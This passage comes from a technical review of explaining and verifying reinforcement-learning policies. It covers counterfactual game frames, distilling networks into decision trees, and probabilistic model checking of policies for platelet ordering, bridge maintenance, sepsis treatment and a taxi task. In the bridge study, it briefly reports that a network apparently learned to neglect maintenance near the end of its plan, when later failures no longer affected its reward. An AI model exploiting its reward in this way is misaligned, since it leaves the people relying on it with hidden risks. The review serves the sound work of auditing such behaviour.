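The Pacman agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent choosing at random would match the target 20% or 17% of the time. The older method does little better than chance for most of the agents. Yet its frames had helped 27 of 30 people find the flawed Space Invaders agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that this is because the method does not change the objects an agent ignores. The frames could therefore reveal that the agent was blind to its ship, even though most of the frames were wrong about what would change its decision. This illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation can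 help its users without being faithful.

The validity figures are approximate because the agents normally receive four successive frames, which let them detect motion, but the generators produce only one. Huber and colleagues repeated that frame four times, so the agents reacted to a scene in which nothing moved.

### Better understanding without better trust

Huber and colleagues also ran an online study of the three Pacman agents. One had learned to chase blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to avoid ghosts. Participants saw five moments of each agent's play, chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, and were asked to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy, for up to one point per agent. A control group saw only the original frames, while each of two other groups also saw counterfactual frames from one of the two methods.

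The control group scored 0.8 out of 3 on average, the group that saw the older method's frames scored 1.18, and the GANterfactual-RL group scored 1.65, significantly better than both of the others. However, each group began with 30 people, and the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the other counterfactual group and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion, never looking at the counterfactuals, could not apply to the control group. If the excluded people were less careful than average, removing them would have raised the scores of the groups that saw explanations.

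Participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices, so there was no sign that they helped people judge when to trust each agent. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, while the agent that chased blue ghosts scored 2,036 points in 708 steps. Someone who correctly identified both strategies could still assume that surviving longer earns more points.

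Counterfactuals also did not make people more satisfied. In the first task, the control group rated its material 3.77 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the 3.20 from the group that saw the older method's frames. The GANterfactual-RL group was no more satisfied than the control group, and some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures.

### Use in safety work

Olson and colleagues intended their method for acceptance testing, in which a user examines an agent before deploying it. Counterfactual frames can help the user notice when an agent scores well despite a wrong strategy, as with the agent that played well without seeing its own ship. A developer can also feed each generated frame back to the agent and discard those in which it does not take the target action. This check is not enough on its own, because an agent may take the target action in response to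 an invisible change or an image that could never come from the game.

GANterfactual-RL could still fail to distinguish the robot that reads its lidar from the robot that has memorised the room. If both had cameras and took the same action in every frame recorded in the fixed room, the method would have identical training data for both and would learn the same translations. The difference could show only if the two robots were run on the altered frames and one of those frames happened to move a pillar without moving the door.

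Counterfactual frames do not give a probability of failure. Both research teams chose moments that they expected to be informative, so the frames do not represent ordinary use. Each frame also covers a single decision and does not show whether the new action would lead to a crash or how often such a scene would occur. A validity of 70% measures how well the generator works, not how safely the agent plays. To estimate the probability of failure after a changed decision, an analyst needs a model of what follows, in which they can replace one action with another and recompute the risk.

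### Scenes the agent could never reach

Generated frames sometimes show impossible scenes. Olson and colleagues' model drew two submarines for Seaquest, a game that only ever has one. Other frames look normal but could not follow from the current situation. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives an example in which a chess player asks a program when a certain move would be best. The program returns a position very similar to the current one, but the player cannot act on this explanation because no sequence of legal moves leads from the current position to the one shown.

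Gajcin and Dusparic argue that researchers have borrowed their definition of a counterfactual from classifiers, whose inputs are independent of one another. For an agent, the distance between two states should include the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. They also propose that explanations could vary the agent's goal, its priorities or an outside event as well as the image, and could account for a whole plan or policy instead of one action. For example, a self-driving taxi might take a long route to collect another passenger, and no change to the camera image would explain that.

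Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) put part of this into practice in *RACCER*, a search method they tested on two small grid games. Starting from the present state, the method tries sequences of actions and keeps the states in which the agent would choose a′. It favors states that are few steps away, that the agent is likely to reach under its own policy, and in which the agent would still choose a′ if chance events turned out differently.

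Every counterfactual RACCER found was valid, while 58% and 46% of GANterfactual-RL's were valid on the same two games. The comparison gives RACCER an advantage because GANterfactual-RL is designed for images. RACCER found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases in one game and a fifth in the other, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. In a study with 121 participants, people who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The RACCER group was no better at choosing the right agent for a given purpose.

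RACCER estimates the probability that the agent will choose a′ after a given sequence of actions. Each estimate comes from ten simulations. Even if the agent chose a′ in all ten, the chance that it would choose something else could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Whether a counterfactual should be reachable through the robot's own actions depends on its purpose. A reachable one can show how the robot might get into trouble in the room as it stands. But the robot cannot move pillars, so a search limited to its actions would never produce the scene that matters to an owner who plans to rearrange the room. Sequences of actions are also harder to follow than single pictures. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a driving simulation, along with sequences of actions that would have changed the outcome, and found that the sequences did not help non-experts diagnose or correct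 the failures.

### More recent methods

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate scenes that a user could bring about by changing the agent's surroundings. Their agent has a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. They train a second model on the same data in reverse order to predict the earlier state from the later one and the action between them. When a user names the action they wanted the agent to take, this reverse model generates an image of what the world should have looked like beforehand.

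Singh and colleagues tested the method on agents that make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. In each of four scenarios, they removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to identify the change from 16 possible answers. The 37 people who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the 33 who did not. The agents had been deliberately trained to cope badly with any change, so the results may not carry over to more robust agents. Singh and colleagues also do not report whether the agents would take the desired action in the generated scenes. Participants who saw the images reported more trust in the agent, even though it had failed in every scenario, so their greater trust is not evidence that they could better judge when to trust it.

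Diffusion models have become a major tool for explaining image classifiers, according to *FiRe* (2026), which introduces one such method. Work on agents uses them somewhat differently. *Look Back* (2026) adapts a diffusion model of a simple dinosaur game to predict what would have happened if the action had been different but the chance events had been the same, and uses the predictions to train policies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) is closer to the experiments with Atari frames. A language model that can read images proposes one change to a car's front camera image, a diffusion model makes the change, and the researchers rerun the car's planner with all its other inputs fixed. This tests the effect of a chosen change but does not search for the smallest change that would make the car act differently.

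## Copying a policy into a decision tree and proving properties of the tree

A generated image tests an agent on one scene, whereas a proof can cover every scene in a region, including those nobody thought to generate. A proof also has no error probability δ. Proving properties of a neural network takes a lot of computation, so some researchers copy the network's policy into a decision tree and prove properties of the tree instead.

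### Checking the network directly

Marzari and colleagues describe single-decision checks, in which software determines whether any input in a given region makes the network choose a forbidden action, such as "forward" when a pillar is straight ahead. One type of software passes the whole region through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each output. If the score for "forward" lies between −1.0 and 0.2 and the score for "left" lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the robot cannot choose "forward" anywhere in the region. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones. The software then splits the region into smaller pieces and checks each one. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

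An exact solver searches for an input that breaks the rule and returns it if one exists. Many policy networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver has fixed which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

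Such a problem is called NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Marzari and colleagues credit this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. The problem is NP-hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network of such units can encode a logical puzzle, so that finding an input that produces the forbidden output solves the puzzle.

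A multi-step check, which determines whether any run can reach an unsafe state, is harder still. According to *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), checking all the steps at once requires one copy of the network per step. For a network of 300 units and a run of 200 steps, the solver must handle 60,000 units. It can instead check a few steps at a time, passing a slightly enlarged set of reachable states to the next few steps, but the enlargements accumulate, and the set may eventually include collisions that could never happen.

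Single-step checks need much less computation, but they cannot replace this analysis. If the robot needs a metre to stop on a slippery floor, a proof that it never chooses "forward" within half a metre of a pillar does not rule out a collision.

Some tools map all the inputs in a region that lead to a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. A sampling-based method covered about 90% of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds. The faster method is useful for debugging, but a developer cannot assume that the remaining inputs are safe. The survey found no standard benchmark for comparing tools on multi-step checks.

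### How VIPER builds a tree

A decision tree is a series of questions about the state, such as "is the nearest pillar within 0.8 metres?" Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the action. Questions and leaves are both called nodes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a network. It repeats four steps:

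1. It runs the current policy and records the states it visits. The current policy is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. It labels each state with the action the network would take there, and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a training sample from the data, choosing each state s with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the return the network expects from s, and the second term is the return it expects after the worst possible action.
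4. It fits a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best of the trees.

The first step covers states that the tree reaches through its own mistakes. If the tree drifts closer to a pillar than the network ever would, the network's runs contain no example of how to recover. VIPER records the state and the action the network outputs for it.

The third step makes the tree most accurate where mistakes lose the most reward. On open floor, a wrong turn might add two steps and reduce the robot's total reward by 0.02. Beside a pillar, a wrong move replaces a reward of +1 with −1, a loss of 2. VIPER is therefore 100 times as likely to pick the state beside the pillar. This weight is the gap between Q-values that Grushin and colleagues later used as a proxy for criticality.

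Bastani and colleagues use a constructed example to show why counting a policy's disagreements with its teacher is not enough. One policy differs from the teacher at only one step of a run and earns nothing, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward. They also prove that, with their weighting, the reward lost over a run grows no faster than the run's length times the training error. The proof requires a type of training objective that decision trees don't have, so the guarantee does not apply to VIPER.

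### What the solvers proved

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on tasks including toy Pong, a simplified Atari Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent; cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright; and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score | Property checked | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
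| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five states can change before the action does | Under 3 s per state |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The ball never gets past the paddle | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 are enough | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None | – |

The scores for Atari Pong and cart-pole are the highest possible. VIPER's weighting also kept the trees small. DAGGER, an older algorithm that treats all mistakes as equally serious, needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Pong.

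For Atari Pong, the solver measured how much the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This is easy for a tree because each leaf covers a box of states, so the solver can find the distance to every box with a different action and take the smallest. Bastani and colleagues also ran Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, on a network trained for the same game. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Measuring the tree's robustness to input changes doesn't establish that it wins at Pong, which would require a model of how the game responds.

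The dynamics of toy Pong can be written down as a model that a solver can check. The solver considers every case in which the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves down at a speed within set limits. If the ball is moving up again within 40 steps in every case, it returns to the upper half and the same argument applies to the next bounce, so the tree never loses.

The first attempt at the proof failed because the solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The same tree had achieved a perfect average score over 50 games, but 50 games without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways, by adding a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action and by making the paddle slightly longer. With either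 change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. The failure probability is then exactly zero for the starting positions and speeds the proof covers in that frictionless game.

The cart-pole proof is much weaker. It covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step run, starts from a small range of nearly upright positions, and replaces the true equations of motion with linear approximations. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the cart-pole system would settle back to its balanced position. Neither the tree nor the network had this property, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers had to train another three-node tree, with a conventional controller as its teacher. They then proved, again using approximate equations, that the system settles under this tree's control when it starts in a small region around the balanced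 position.

### The proof applies only to the tree

A developer who wants to rely on one of these proofs has to deploy the tree in place of the network. Even if the tree and the network agree on 99.9% of recorded states, they may differ in a state that leads to a crash. In toy Pong, the original network did not make the mistake that the solver found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues point out that the network might make others, so repairing the tree provided no evidence that the network was safe.

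The exception is a tree that gives the same action as the network in every possible state, which is the aim of the 2023 work on equivalent trees. Any property proved for such a tree also holds for the network.

The Atari Pong tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. If the input came from a camera, other software would have to extract these numbers from the picture, and a proof about the tree would not cover errors in that software. The proof for toy Pong also would not apply if the ball moved faster than the stated limit.

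Changes made after a proof can also invalidate it. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) turns verified controllers into decision trees. Some of these controllers allow several actions in each state, and the tool can simplify the tree by keeping only one per state. Suppose a controller guarantees that a robot will eventually reach a door, and allows it either to drive towards the door or to turn on the spot. If the simplified tree always selects the turn, the robot spins forever. The guarantee no longer holds even though the controller allowed both actions. A developer therefore has to verify the final tree.

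### Whether a large tree is still an explanation

The 769-node tree for Atari Pong has 385 leaves, so if it were perfectly balanced, a person could follow any decision by answering about nine questions. The deployed agent goes through the same questions, so the path through the tree accurately shows how it chose the action. The path does not fully explain why the action is a good one. For example, it might show that the paddle moves up because the ball is above a certain height and moving quickly, but not why the tree uses that height.

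Understanding the whole policy is much harder. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, so reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 13 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the rules interact over a run. A tree this large can explain individual decisions, but it hardly explains the policy as a whole.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured these two kinds of readability separately. They rewrote policies as plain Python programs without loops or hidden operations. They used the time needed to compute one action to estimate how easily a person could follow a decision, and the program's size to estimate how easily a person could read the whole policy. Trees computed actions faster than neural networks, but some small networks had smaller programs than trees.

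No people took part in these tests, and a short program full of multiplications may be harder to understand than a longer one with simple questions. Saulières describes one user study in which people found trees easier to interpret than a network. Even a small tree is hard to interpret if its inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels rather than quantities that mean something to an engineer, such as the distance to the nearest pillar.

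### What smaller trees cost

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied published networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows average scores for five of their ten agents.

| Task | Network | Tree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 | −2% |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 | +56% |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | −44% |
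| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | −54% |

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the Lunar Lander network had overfitted, meaning it had learned details that didn't help in new runs, and that the simpler tree left these out. The large losses came on two simulated robots with many joints to coordinate. In half-cheetah, VIPER's much larger tree lost only 4%, but its teacher scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

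They then pruned the trees. Their most successful method removes the branches that the agent uses least often and puts them back if the average reward falls too far. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237 and one with 32 leaves scored 206, although both scores varied widely between runs.

Ringer and Tokic's method could be dangerous in safety work. Suppose a branch stops the robot from hitting a glass door that it meets once in 10,000 runs. The method would probably delete this branch, because it is rarely used and removing it lowers the average reward by only 0.0002. Developers who prune a tree therefore need to recheck its safety property as well as its score.

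Researchers can also train the tree directly from rewards instead of copying a network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a tree with the same kind of algorithm used for networks. In tests reported in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning and were consistently among the best readable policies. Direct training avoids losses from imitation, but a small tree may still be unable to represent the best policy.

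When the developer has a complete Markov decision process, software can search for a good small tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but needs a tree up to four questions deep. The best tree with at most two levels of questions takes 13.3 steps.

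The tool dtPaynt first computes the best policy without a limit on size. A solver then checks whether a tree of the chosen depth can represent that policy. If not, dtPaynt divides the possible trees into two sets and repeats the process on each. It discards a set if the best policy allowed there would do no better than a tree it has already found.

Andriushchenko and colleagues score each tree on a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 1 is the best possible policy. For a model of a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced an existing tree from 236 questions to 22 and kept a score of 0.99. dtPaynt was less successful where good policies need deep trees. In one maze, it found a tree 25 times smaller than the original, but that tree scored only 0.76.

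Sometimes a tree is large only because the policy it copies is needlessly complicated. For another model, with a million states, copying one optimal policy produced a tree with about 393,000 questions. dtPaynt found an equally good policy that needs no questions. That policy always tries the same action and picks one at random where that action is unavailable. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) gives up some performance to make trees easier to explain.

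A tree can score 0.99 and still fail much more often than the best policy. Suppose the best policy reaches its goal safely with probability 0.999 and a random policy with probability 0.5. A tree that scores 0.99 then succeeds with probability 0.994, so it fails with probability 0.006, six times the best policy's 0.001. Because dtPaynt works with a complete model, a developer can compute the tree's failure probability directly and set a limit on it.

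### The choice between a tree and a network

Supporters of readable policies argue that explanations added after training can be incomplete or misleading. *SPOT* (2025) makes this case for trees of limited size, in which a person can follow every decision and understand each rule. Mistakes are also much easier to find and correct in a tree than in a neural network, where each parameter affects many decisions. In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues could see which part of the tree caused the failure, correct it by hand and repeat the proof within seconds.

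The main argument against trees is that they can perform much worse than the original network on difficult tasks. If a tree controlling a walking robot scores half as much as the network, the robot might fall more often, and replacing the network would then make it less safe. Kohler and colleagues copied networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. None of these policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state the researchers described with 180 numbers. No type of policy was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance of readability and performance in Pong, but a small network did in Lunar Lander.

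Trees' advantage in solving time may also have narrowed since 2018. Marzari and colleagues find that newer tools that calculate ranges handle policy networks better than exact solvers do. Multi-step checks are still difficult with trees. A tree with 16 leaves allows up to 16⁴⁰ leaf sequences over 40 steps, although the solver for toy Pong ruled out the bad ones quickly.

Whichever policy the developer chooses, someone has to decide which properties to prove. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a lunar lander would ever push itself downwards when close to the ground. Proving that it never does so would not rule out the lander drifting off the side of the screen. Kohler and colleagues describe designing checks that cover every risk as an open problem.

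When a task has meaningful inputs and a reliable model, a tree that performs as well as the network is the better choice because the developer can inspect it and prove properties of the deployed policy. If the tree performs much worse, the developer can keep the network and use a tree to describe a safety filter around it, or use model checking to compute probabilities for the network's behaviour.

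## Model checking a policy that orders blood platelets

A developer can still compute a neural network's probability of failure without copying the network into a tree, as long as a complete model of the task exists. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) computes this probability for a network that orders platelets for a blood bank, then repeats the computation on altered versions of the network to find out what its safety depends on.

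Platelets help blood clot, and hospitals give them to patients with cancer or severe bleeding. They come only from volunteer donors and keep for about five days. A blood bank that orders too many has to throw some away, and one that orders too few may run out when a patient needs them.

### The ordering task

Gross models a regional blood bank in the Netherlands where demand averages about 144 pools of platelets a week (a pool combines platelets from several donors). To keep the model small, he counts pools in units of four and limits storage to 30 units.

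The agent orders platelets only on weekdays. It receives the day of the week and the number of units with one, two, three, four or five days left before they expire. It can order up to 30 units, as long as they would fit in storage, and the delivery arrives the next morning. Demand is random, and its average ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The blood bank hands out its oldest platelets first and discards any that expire. The agent trained on 25,000 simulated runs, with a penalty of 5 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each expired unit.

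### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Applying a policy settles that choice and produces a Markov chain, which consists only of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

A chain with three states is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a blood bank is Stocked, Low or Empty each morning. From Stocked, it stays Stocked with probability 0.9 and becomes Low with probability 0.1. When it is Low, its policy places a small order, after which it becomes Stocked with probability 0.8 and Empty with probability 0.2. Let S(k) and L(k) be the probabilities of becoming Empty within k days, starting from Stocked and from Low. Both are 0 when k is 0, and each further day follows from the one before:

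S(k) = 0.9 × S(k − 1) + 0.1 × L(k − 1)

L(k) = 0.8 × S(k − 1) + 0.2

| Days allowed | Probability of Empty, from Stocked | Probability of Empty, from Low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.216 |

The calculation covers every possible run, so there is no δ. Without a time limit, S and L have the same values on both sides of the equations, and the only solution is S = L = 1, which means the blood bank is certain to run out eventually. Only a question with a time limit is therefore informative.

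The tool COOL-MC builds such chains for neural networks. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, the paper that introduced it, connected a standard toolkit for training agents to Storm, an open-source model checker. The user describes the task in a modelling language called PRISM, and COOL-MC then builds the chain in three steps:

1. It gives the starting state to the network and records the action that the network outputs.
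2. It looks up every state that can follow this action and adds each one to the chain, together with its probability.
3. It repeats the process for each new state until no new ones appear.

The tool stops exploring at any state where the answer is already known, such as one where the stock has run out. For the platelet policy, the chain has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions. The full Markov decision process, which includes every order the agent could have placed, has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions.

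COOL-MC then passes the chain to Storm, which solves the equations. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives Storm's default precision as 10⁻⁶ and includes an example in which loosening it to 0.1 changed the computed probability from 0.63 to 0.58. This setting matters mainly for questions without a time limit, where Storm may solve the equations by repeated approximation. A question about 200 steps needs only 200 rounds of calculation, so the only errors come from rounding.

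### The probability of running out

The main query in the platelet study is

P=? [ F≤200 "empty" ]

"P=?" means "what is the probability", "F" means "at some point in the future", and "≤200" sets the time limit. The query returns the probability that the blood bank reaches a state with no stock within 200 steps. If "≤0.05" replaces "=?", the query returns yes or no, depending on whether that probability is at most 5%.

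Storm computes a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps. The probability of reaching full storage, which Gross treats as a sign of potential waste, is 1.1%. Each day takes two steps in the model, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are about 100 days. If the risk continued at the same rate, the chance of running out within a year would be about 10%.

Another query computes the probability that the stock stays at five units or more until it drops to zero in a single step. This probability is 1.5%, so about half of the stockouts happen without a period of low stock in which a person could intervene.

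These probabilities are exact for the model, but they miss some cases in which patients go without platelets. The model counts the stock after the morning delivery. If patients need ten units on a Wednesday and the blood bank has only six, an order arriving on Thursday morning brings the stock above zero again, and the query records no stockout. It can record one only after a day without an order, such as a Saturday or Sunday. The probability of unmet demand could therefore be considerably higher than 2.9%. Full storage is also an imperfect measure of waste, because platelets can expire when the storage is half empty.

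Storm can also search the full Markov decision process for the best policy. Gross reports that the optimal probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for running out and exactly 0 for full storage. Comparing the trained agent with these optima may be unfair, because the agent had to balance shortages against waste. A policy that only has to avoid running out can keep the storage nearly full, and one that only has to avoid full storage can order very little. Volk and colleagues describe queries that optimise one goal while keeping another above a set level, which would allow a fairer comparison.

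### Explanations with their own safety numbers

The probability of running out does not show why the network orders what it does. Gross uses four methods to explain the network's behaviour, all linked to the Markov chain.

The first is to remove one input at a time. He sets the input's weights in the network's first layer to zero, rebuilds the chain and computes the probability again. Removing the number of units with five days left raises the probability of running out from 2.9% to about 33%, and removing the number with four days left raises it to about 29%. The probability of full storage depends most on the number of units on their last day, and removing that input raises it from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

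Removing the day of the week slightly reduces the probability of running out. This is surprising because the agent cannot order at weekends, so a good policy would build up stock on Fridays. The result suggests that the network makes little use of the weekday to prevent stockouts.

Giving an input zero weight makes the network behave as if there were never any fresh platelets, which is not quite the same as missing information. The network may then choose an order too large for the storage. Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. In the platelet model, that could mean ordering nothing, so some of the rise to 33% may come from this rule.

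Permutation measures each input's influence without changing the network. Gross shuffles the values of one input across states, leaves the others unchanged, and records how often the network's action changes. He labels each state with the input that has the most influence there, then uses Storm to compute the average time until the policy first reaches a state with each label. The number of units on their last day has the most influence in the starting state. The weekday first becomes the most influential input after about 3 steps on average, and the number of units with three days left after about 21. These times don't measure how often each input is the most influential.

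The results for pending orders depend on what each method measures. Removing this input changes neither safety probability, yet permutation ranks it first in some states. Gross suggests that the network infers what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that each order arrives before the agent places the next one, so nothing is pending when it chooses. Shuffling the input may still change the network's output during the steps in which the model draws the day's demand, when that output has no effect.

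Labelling each state with the network's action makes it possible to check which order sizes the policy uses and how soon. Most appear fairly soon, but six or seven of the 31 never do (the paper gives both figures). The policy would take about 400 million steps on average, or more than 500,000 years, to place its first order for 19 units. Simulated runs would almost certainly miss this order, but a manager who wanted to rule out orders of a particular size could check the chain for them.

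The last method replaces one action with another wherever the policy uses it. In the three-state example, suppose that a large order reduces the probability of going from Low to Empty from 0.2 to 0.05. Replacing the small order with the large one then lowers the three-day probability of running out from 0.038 to 0.0095. The difference measures how much of the risk depends on that choice:

effect of a change = P(failure under the altered policy) − P(failure under the original policy)

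Gross replaced every order for 14 units, which the network places in 11.8% of the chain's states, with an order for 6. The probability of running out fell from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of full storage fell from 0.0105 to 0.0103. He concludes that the network orders 14 units when it already has plenty of stock. The 0.0003 drop in the probability of running out, computed in the same way as the original 0.029, quantifies the explanation that these orders do little to prevent stockouts.

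However, this number has the same weakness as the query. An order for 6 units prevents an empty store the next morning as reliably as an order for 14, so the change could leave more patients without platelets two days later and still have almost no effect on the result. The share of states in which the network places these orders can also differ from the share of days, so it may place them rarely. Repeating the test with a query about unmet demand would provide much better evidence for Gross's conclusion.

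### What the method needs

COOL-MC needs a known model with discrete states and actions. The policy must also choose its action from the current state alone. A developer can let the policy use past events by adding them to the state, but this increases the number of states.

The model must also describe demand correctly. Gross's version treats each day's demand as independent of the day before, although a patient who needs platelets today may well need them again tomorrow. It also limits demand to 20 units a day. Without that limit, the same type of distribution with an average of 8 would exceed 20 on about one Wednesday in 10,000. That probability is far higher than the optimal policy's 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of running out, so the latter is not a reliable estimate for a real blood bank.

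Small errors in a model can have large effects on its results. Volk and colleagues analyse a children's game in which players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of 1/6, the probability of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. Storm can compute such ranges directly, so a blood bank unsure of its demand could calculate a worst case instead of a single probability.

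The chain must also fit in memory. The platelet model's variables allow about 12 billion combinations of values, most of which cannot occur. Counting single pools instead of units of four would multiply that number by about 3,500. Building only the states that the policy reaches keeps the chain small, but the result then covers only those states. If a refrigerator failed and destroyed half the stock, the blood bank could enter a state outside the chain, and the 2.9% would no longer apply.

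Gross ran the platelet analysis on an ordinary laptop processor and 16 GB of memory but does not report how long it took. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used the same type of processor to study bridge maintenance. There, building and checking a chain of 27,856 states took 51 seconds, and some tests that altered the network's inputs took 30 to 42 minutes.

### Bridges, patients and taxis

In the bridge study, a network decides each year how to maintain three bridges on a shared budget. The probability that a bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55% under the network's policy and 0 under the best possible policy. These figures come from largely artificial data, so they do not describe real bridges.

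To test how the network uses the date, Gross altered its input so that the date always fell in the last four years of the plan. The probability of failure rose to 7.5%. The network had apparently learned to neglect maintenance towards the end of the plan, when a collapse after the plan ended would not affect its reward.

The study also shows that an influential input may have little effect on safety. In a gradient-based ranking, the network was more sensitive to the condition of the first bridge than to that of the other two. Yet when Gross replaced the first bridge's ten-point rating with three broad categories, the probability of failure fell only from 3.547% to 3.542%.

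A policy can achieve the best possible safety number and still choose actions for questionable reasons. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a model estimated from about 17,000 patient records. The network's policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in that model. But in 93.4% of states, the most influential input was how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Like the robot that memorised the room, a network that relies so heavily on one input could fail when conditions change, for example in a hospital where doctors give fluids differently.

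Re-verification can also test explanations of a network's inner workings. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) studied a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They used model checking to collect the states the taxi passes through while completing its jobs, 12 states for one job and 206 for two. They then built a graph in which each node is a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, and each link shows how strongly two neurons' activity is correlated. They used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the neurons with the strongest links to other important neurons.

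For two jobs, the most important inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When Gross and Spieker disconnected them, the probability of completing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, the value expected if the taxi picked one of the four destinations at random. Disconnecting the top inputs for a single job reduced the probability of completing it from 1 to 0. These results support the ranking, but Gross and Spieker do not report what happens when they disconnect low-ranked inputs. If that also stopped the taxi from completing its jobs, the test would not show that the ranking had identified the most important inputs.

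The same kind of chain can be built for other types of policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) builds it from the choices of a language model. In the weight-space programming study, Gross had language models write every weight of a small network, without training, and checked the resulting networks with Storm. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, which covered three simple tasks, the network's success probability was within 10⁻⁴ of the best possible.

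In one run with a stricter safety requirement, accuracy was misleading. The taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, but met the requirement with probability 1 because its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result. The language model then edited the weights to correct those mistakes, which raised accuracy to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the network and the probability returned to 1.

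The language models also write notes on what each neuron is for, such as sending the taxi to refuel while it carries a passenger. Gross proposes testing each note by disabling the neuron and checking the network again. If the taxi then breaks the fuel requirement, the neuron helps the network meet it. He has not yet reported such a test. His networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so it is unclear whether language models could write reliable notes for larger ones.

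## Explaining a safety filter with decision trees

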